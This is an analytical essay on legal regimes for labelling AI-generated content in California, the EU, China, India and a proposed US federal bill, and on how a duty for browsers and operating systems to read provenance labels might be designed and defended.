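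Two less prominent changes in the proposed text matter more for browsers. AB 853 covers data "embedded into or attached to" content, and the amendment added data "otherwise associated with" it. That wording would cover a manifest stored online that a platform finds through a watermark. The amendment also extended the ban on stripping this data to files that users download from a platform. A browser receives a copy of the platform's file, so this extension would make it clearer that the copy should keep its label.

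The bill had no registered supporters or opponents when the committee took it up on April 16, 2026. The April analysis doesn't cover what happened to the bill afterward, and the January duties described above come from AB 853 as the governor signed it.

### The European Union, China and India

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable way. Businesses and other professional users must tell people when they publish a deepfake. The Act's introductory text, as quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints as possible marking techniques. Under that text, the marking duty should not cover AI that mainly assists with standard editing, which would exempt removing a speck of dust from a photo.

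The EU originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for AI generators to start adding machine-readable marks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027, so their deadline depends on the transition period the EU finally adopted. A voluntary code of practice gives the technical details. Under its first draft, from December 2025, providers would combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark and offer a free detector.

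Article 50 does not require platforms to look for the marks. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take against risks they identify. This obligation is much looser than California's.

China went further than either, and earlier. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. AI services must add a visible label to content that could confuse the public and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata and then tell users one of three things:

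| What the platform finds | What it must tell users |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the uploader declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

This is the only one of these schemes that grades its warning by the strength of the evidence. It is also meant to catch people who remove the hidden label, because the platform must still act on other signs. But the third category relies partly on detection software, which will sometimes label a real photograph as suspected AI content. App stores must also ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and check its labelling.

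India amended its internet rules in February 2026. Services that people use to create synthetic media must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, take reasonable technical steps to check the answer, and label the upload if it is synthetic.

| Jurisdiction | AI provider marks content | Platform checks for marks | Camera marks content | Browser or operating system reads marks |
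|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | From 2027 | From 2028 | No |
| European Union | Yes | No specific duty | No | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | Large social media | No | No |
| US federal bill | If enacted | If enacted | No | No |

### The federal bill

The *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, a bill from U.S. Senator Brian Schatz, would set national rules. Its definition of AI-generated content is narrower than California's. It covers content only if AI materially changed what a reasonable person would take it to mean and that person would likely believe it was not AI-generated. An obvious cartoon would need no label, nor would a photograph with a speck removed, the kind of edit that embarrassed Meta in 2024.

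Providers of any size would have to add both a visible label and a machine-readable one. Platforms with at least 10 million monthly US users, or more than $1.5 billion in revenue, would have to identify content that carries the machine-readable label and keep that label when users share the content to another platform. The definition of a covered platform includes software applications, but only if they mainly offer a forum for sharing or searching content, and a browser does not.

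The bill mentions operating systems once, in its instructions to a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The group would consider how labels could survive moving between platforms, applications, operating systems or devices. It would have a year to publish standards, and the FTC could treat companies that follow approved standards as complying with the law. The standards might include a common way for browsers to read labels, but the bill would not require browsers to use it.

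The bill also addresses false labels, which California's two statutes largely ignore. It would forbid knowingly adding a false disclosure to deceive someone, and would ban products whose main purpose is to remove labels or put them on genuine content. Courts could award up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, or up to $25,000 for a violation, the same maximums as in the 1998 copyright law that regulated video recorders. The September 5 amendments to AB 853 deleted a similar ban on label-removal tools. California therefore regulates the companies that handle a fake but not the person who strips its label.

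### Early compliance and the price of a violation

SB 942 had been in force for four months by early December 2026, but the evidence so far comes from its first weeks, when Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 companies and found that many had missing or unreliable detectors. Some of the 13 may have too few users for the law to cover them. The result still suggests that many companies were not ready, although they had known about the duty since 2024 and AB 853 had given them seven extra months.

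California's SB 942 requires a company to provide a tool that lets people assess whether its AI system made something, and to use feedback to improve the tool. The statute sets no minimum accuracy, so a detector that misses some of the company's own pictures does not necessarily violate the law. The FCC's standard of "adequate" UHF reception was similarly unmeasurable until the agency added a noise limit.

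The statute does not name C2PA, so a company might comply with another kind of hidden mark. Midjourney embedded no C2PA manifest in August, but that does not prove a violation. Only a test with the company's own detector could show whether another mark exists.

Violators owe $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately for AI providers, platforms and device makers. A provider that had offered no detection tool from August 2 to December 5 would owe

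126 days × $5,000 = $630,000

A full year of penalties would total about $1.8 million, roughly what companies have paid California for ignoring Global Privacy Control. That is a serious sum for a small AI company, but less than Meta or Google would pay for a small engineering team. The total could be higher if a court counted every unlabelled picture as a separate violation, and the text of the law is unclear on this. The maximum EU fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

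The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue under the California law, but viewers cannot. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), the state's Department of Justice said that enforcing AB 853 would require two more lawyers, an analyst and a legal secretary, costing up to about $1 million, which its existing budget could not cover. Four people could not inspect every platform, but they could repeat Indicator's test, which took only a few hundred posts. From January, a result as poor as Instagram's in March 2026 could be the start of a case.

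## What a reading duty for AI labels would have to specify

A bill requiring browsers and phones to read provenance labels, an idea California dropped in September 2025, would need at least six clauses. Earlier schemes offer some evidence on the options for each.

| Clause | Option | Case for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Standard to read | Name one in the statute | Against: P3P was the only format US agencies could use, and browsers abandoned it |
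| | Any widely adopted standard | Against: social networks left to choose read different data |
| | A list that a regulator updates | For: the FCC extended the caption duty to computers and digital sets |
| Display | On request | Against: few parents switched on the V-chip |
| | Automatic | For: Internet Explorer 6 filtered cookies without any set-up |
| No label found | Show nothing | Against: people believe unlabelled fakes slightly more |
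| | Mark every such picture | Against: Chrome held back while most sites lacked HTTPS |
| | Warn only where labels are normal | For: Chrome began with password pages |
| Testing | The industry's own programme | Against: TRUSTe's reviews did not cover P3P |
| | A regulator with measurable limits | For: the FCC's noise limit on UHF tuners |
| False labels | The browser maker answers | Against: a browser can't check whether a label is true |
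| | The labeller answers | For: false P3P policies spread when nobody punished them |
| Penalties | A fixed sum per day | Against: California's privacy fines barely affect the largest companies |
| | A share of turnover | For: the EU's AI Act scales its fines this way |

### Standards, display and missing labels

AI companies use different metadata fields to record that a picture is AI-generated, so a law that only requires reading "provenance data" would leave gaps. IPTC traced several failures in Indicator's March 2026 test to this problem. Meta AI uses an ordinary, unsigned metadata field. OpenAI and Google use signed C2PA manifests but follow different versions of the specification. Instagram appeared to read only the unsigned field, and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest checked both but could interpret OpenAI's manifests and not Google's.

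A regulator's list would therefore have to name versions as well as standards, and require browsers and devices to accept every version in common use. It could include the unsigned field if browsers made clear that anyone can edit it. Watermarks should stay off the list until every browser maker can run the detectors without asking a competitor's permission.

Google's figures show that a label reader checks only a small share of marked content when people have to request each check. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, reports that the checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome handle more than one million requests a day. Google's count of marked images and videos rose from over 100 billion in May to over 180 billion in early October, an increase of roughly half a billion a day, so there is about one check for every 500 newly marked items.

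The law would also have to define "automatic", for instance as a few words that appear beside the picture without a click. Otherwise a browser maker could copy Google Messages, where users press and hold a photo, tap "Info" and look for "How this was made" (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). A browser can use a C2PA manifest to label generated and edited pictures differently, but Google's detector reports only that Google's AI "made or edited" a file.

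If a browser finds no label, it should normally show no notice. An exception for places where labels are normal is attractive but hard to write. A news agency could tell browsers that it signs every photograph on its own site, but a forger would post the fake somewhere else and put the agency's name in the caption. The browser would then have to work out from ordinary text that the picture was being attributed to the agency.

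### Testing, false labels and penalties

The EU's marking rules leave out testing. Article 50 requires no shared test protocol, no audit by anyone independent of the vendor, and no detection tool outside the vendor's control, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). A reading duty could avoid this gap with a set of test files for which the correct result is known:

- pictures with intact manifests from each widely used generator
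- a picture that a social network has resized and signed again
- a fake signed with a revoked certificate, like those from the Nikon Z6 III
- a genuine photograph with a damaged manifest, which the browser should not present as suspicious

The regulator could publish some of the files and keep others secret, so that makers could not design a reader just to pass the test. It would have to repeat the test often, because browsers change every few weeks. Even a perfect score would show only that a reader provides the guarantees in C2PA, which do not include detecting a change to every part of a file. Golaszewski and colleagues think C2PA should include that guarantee.

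Testing the reader cannot catch a lie in the label, because C2PA is what *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) calls a "declarative" system. Whoever knowingly makes a false statement should be held responsible for it, and that may be a photographer using an editing program rather than the software company whose certificate signs the file. The company should have to withdraw its certificate promptly once it knows that its product signs false statements. Browser makers would need a liability shield like the one in AB 566, provided they keep their trust and revocation lists up to date.

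Penalties would have to be scaled to companies with hundreds of millions of users. At AB 853's rate of $5,000 a day, a browser maker could ignore the law for about $1.8 million a year. California's age-signal law, AB 1043, instead allows up to $2,500 per affected child for negligence and $7,500 for an intentional violation, according to the amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026). At $2,500 per user, the fine for 730 affected users would equal a year of daily fines, and the fine for a million would be $2.5 billion. A per-user fine capped at a share of the company's turnover would avoid both extremes.

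### One picture, three versions of the law

The table follows an AI-generated picture with a valid C2PA manifest after someone posts it to a social network. It assumes that every viewer uses a browser and that the law has required all browsers to include a label reader. It ends with the viewer noticing the label, because nobody has a good measurement of how many people then act on it.

| Step | Opt-in reader | Automatic display | Automatic display, and the network keeps labels | Where the numbers come from |
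|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest survives the upload | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Assumed |
| Reader is active | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 measured for the V-chip in Philadelphia; 1.00 assumes nobody turns it off |
| Viewer notices | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Assumed; people who opt in look harder |
| **Share of viewers reached** | **0.24%** | **1.5%** | **27%** | |

The 5% survival rate is generous, since none of the eight platforms that The Washington Post tested kept the manifest. If no manifests survived upload, the first two versions of the law would reach nobody. Automatic display makes the result about six times larger, but it is still very small because the main limit in both versions is how few manifests survive upload.

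Keeping labels is not enough either. If the network kept them but the reader stayed opt-in, the law would reach 0.90 × 0.08 × 0.60, or 4.3% of viewers. If the network kept them and the reader was on by default, the main limit would be how many viewers noticed the label. If only 15% did, the law would reach 13.5% of viewers instead of 27%. The label experiments suggest that the viewers it reached would become slightly more doubtful on average.

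### Apps, operating systems and AB 1043

Many people see pictures in a social network's own app, where their browser never handles the file, so a duty on browsers would miss those pictures. If the duty fell instead on the operating system, which runs underneath every app, inspecting what an app displays would not be enough. By the time a picture reaches the screen, the app has usually turned the file into plain pixels, which don't carry the manifest.

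A workable duty would require operating systems to offer a label-checking service and apps to use it. California's AB 1043, passed in 2025, divides the work in a similar way. From January 1, 2027, an operating system must ask for the main user's age when someone sets up an account on a device. It then tells app developers which of four brackets the user falls into: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Developers must request this signal when someone downloads and launches their app. The law then treats them as knowing the user's age range, so they can't escape responsibility by ignoring the signal.

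AB 1043 is a useful precedent for the form of a duty, and it shows that California will regulate operating systems even though Governor Newsom objected to doing so in 2024. It is less useful for judging whether label reading would work. The age signal, which follows the tradition of Lessig and Resnick's kids mode, is a single fact that a parent enters once, and the operating system doesn't have to examine anyone's files. There is also no experience yet of how the law works in practice, and the deadline for devices already in use is July 2027.

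Legislators also considered extending the law to browsers. According to EFF, AB 1856, a 2026 bill to amend the law, would have required all browsers and websites to request users' ages. The legislature had removed that requirement by July, a change EFF (2026) welcomed, and the governor signed the rest in September. Buffy Wicks wrote both this bill and AB 853, which also lost its browser provisions. EFF objected on speech, privacy and security grounds. The privacy objection would not apply to a label reader that checks files on the user's device and collects no data.

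### Small browsers, privacy and ageing standards

A volunteer project can't easily afford a compliance department. AB 1856 exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, share and modify it. The same wording would work badly for browsers, because it would exempt Firefox, which has many millions of users, but not a tiny commercial browser. A user threshold, such as the two million a month that AB 853 sets for platforms, would be fairer. Small makers that wanted to comply anyway could use Google's free validation library.

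Privacy depends on where the label is checked. A browser can validate an embedded manifest without contacting anyone, but the public SynthID Detector requires people to upload the file and sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. A reading duty could require local checking by default and forbid the browser from sending a picture anywhere unless the user asks. A suitable model is the clause in AB 1856 that requires operating systems to send only the minimum information necessary and not to share it for other purposes.

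Any standard named in a law will become outdated. The California Legislature's summary of AB 853 refers to "widely adopted specifications", which can change without a new statute, but companies can argue about which ones qualify. A regulator's list is clearer, provided someone has a duty to review it. Browsers and devices would also have to keep reading old formats for years, since people will keep looking at photographs signed under them.

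The hardest objection is that people who want to deceive can use a generator that adds no label. In 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* found that only a minority of providers used machine-readable marks. Even a company that labels output from its public product may not label output from other versions. In October 2025, the version of OpenAI's Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor C2PA data.

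Legal pressure to mark AI pictures is now stronger. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU gave generators already on the market a four-month grace period from August 2, 2026. This pressure should lead to marks on more AI pictures, including many that people share carelessly without meaning to mislead anyone. A determined forger will still avoid the scheme, even if browsers are required to read the marks.

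### Compelled display and the First Amendment

In the United States, a browser maker could challenge a rule requiring automatic display as compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them.

The best precedent for a label is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would pay no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require advertisements like his to disclose those costs. Under *Zauderer*, a government can make advertisers give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *American Meat Institute v. Department of Agriculture* (2014), a federal appeals court applied this lenient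 test to country-of-origin labels on meat, although their purpose was not to prevent deception. A label saying that a picture came from an AI model also describes origin.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) weakens the comparison. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. A browser maker would argue that it too would have to describe something that isn't its own, a stranger's picture. The government could reply that the browser is only reporting the result of its own check and passing on what the labeller said. That reply seems reasonable, but no court has considered it, because no such duty exists.

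*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) suggests how to word the duty. In that case, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It held that the reports went beyond factual information and made companies take positions on contested questions. Requiring browsers to display "OpenAI states that its AI generated this picture" would be much safer than requiring them to display "misleading", which would risk being blocked on the same grounds.

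*Kohls v. Bonta* concerned two laws on election deepfakes. One required parodies to carry a disclaimer in text at least as large as any other text in the video. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of that law, finding that the disclaimer would have filled the whole screen on Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris. In August 2025 he ruled against both laws. He found that the second, which required platforms to remove or label certain deepfakes, conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content.

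A state's reading duty could also face a Section 230 challenge, though it would regulate a browser feature and not penalise the browser maker for what a picture shows. Congress could remove that doubt by passing the duty itself, but the First Amendment question would remain. The duty would be easier to defend on First Amendment grounds if users could turn the label off, and easiest if the browser showed it only on request, but very few people would see a label they had to ask for.

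### Platform duties, procurement and voluntary adoption

A duty on platforms alone would achieve much of what a duty on browsers and devices would. The platform receives the file first and can label it in its app as well as on its website. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded the output of ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and often stripped the signals afterwards.

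Under the assumptions above, platform labels on 61% of pictures would reach 18% of viewers (0.61 × 0.30) without any help from a browser. If platforms also kept the data, a browser could label most of the pictures the platforms missed, adding about 10.5 percentage points (0.39 × 0.90 × 0.30) among people using a browser. If we also assume that one viewer in five uses a browser, the gain across all viewers is only about two points.

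The gain could be larger in some places. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a June 2025 audit in which Instagram's AI labels did not appear on its website, and a browser could have shown labels there if the files had kept their data. A browser could also read labels on news sites, blogs and shops, which platform laws do not cover. Enforcement would also be simpler. A legislative analysis of AB 853, quoted by LexBlog, argued that enforcement is "more feasible" because there are few camera makers, and there are even fewer major browsers.

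Public procurement avoids most of the constitutional difficulty, since a government can choose what it buys. It could buy only phones and browsers that display C2PA data automatically, and once a company has built the feature, offering it to everyone costs little. But the company might offer it only as a setting for office administrators. Governments can also label what they publish. In October 2026 the UK government's communications service announced a trial of C2PA labels on some of its content. US agencies had done the same with P3P, but this did not keep browser makers interested in it.

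Voluntary adoption has the best record, because browser makers introduced HTTPS warnings without any law. They could also withdraw a misleading label without waiting for the law to change. But Google's tools still read labels only on request, and Apple is building a separate system for its own cameras. A legal duty would add most if each company kept reading mainly the labels that suit its own products, and little if Chrome, Safari and Edge all began to display C2PA labels automatically.

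Legislators don't have to choose immediately. California's ban on stripping labels takes effect on January 1, 2027, and repeating The Washington Post's test a few months later would show whether browsers are receiving any labels to read.
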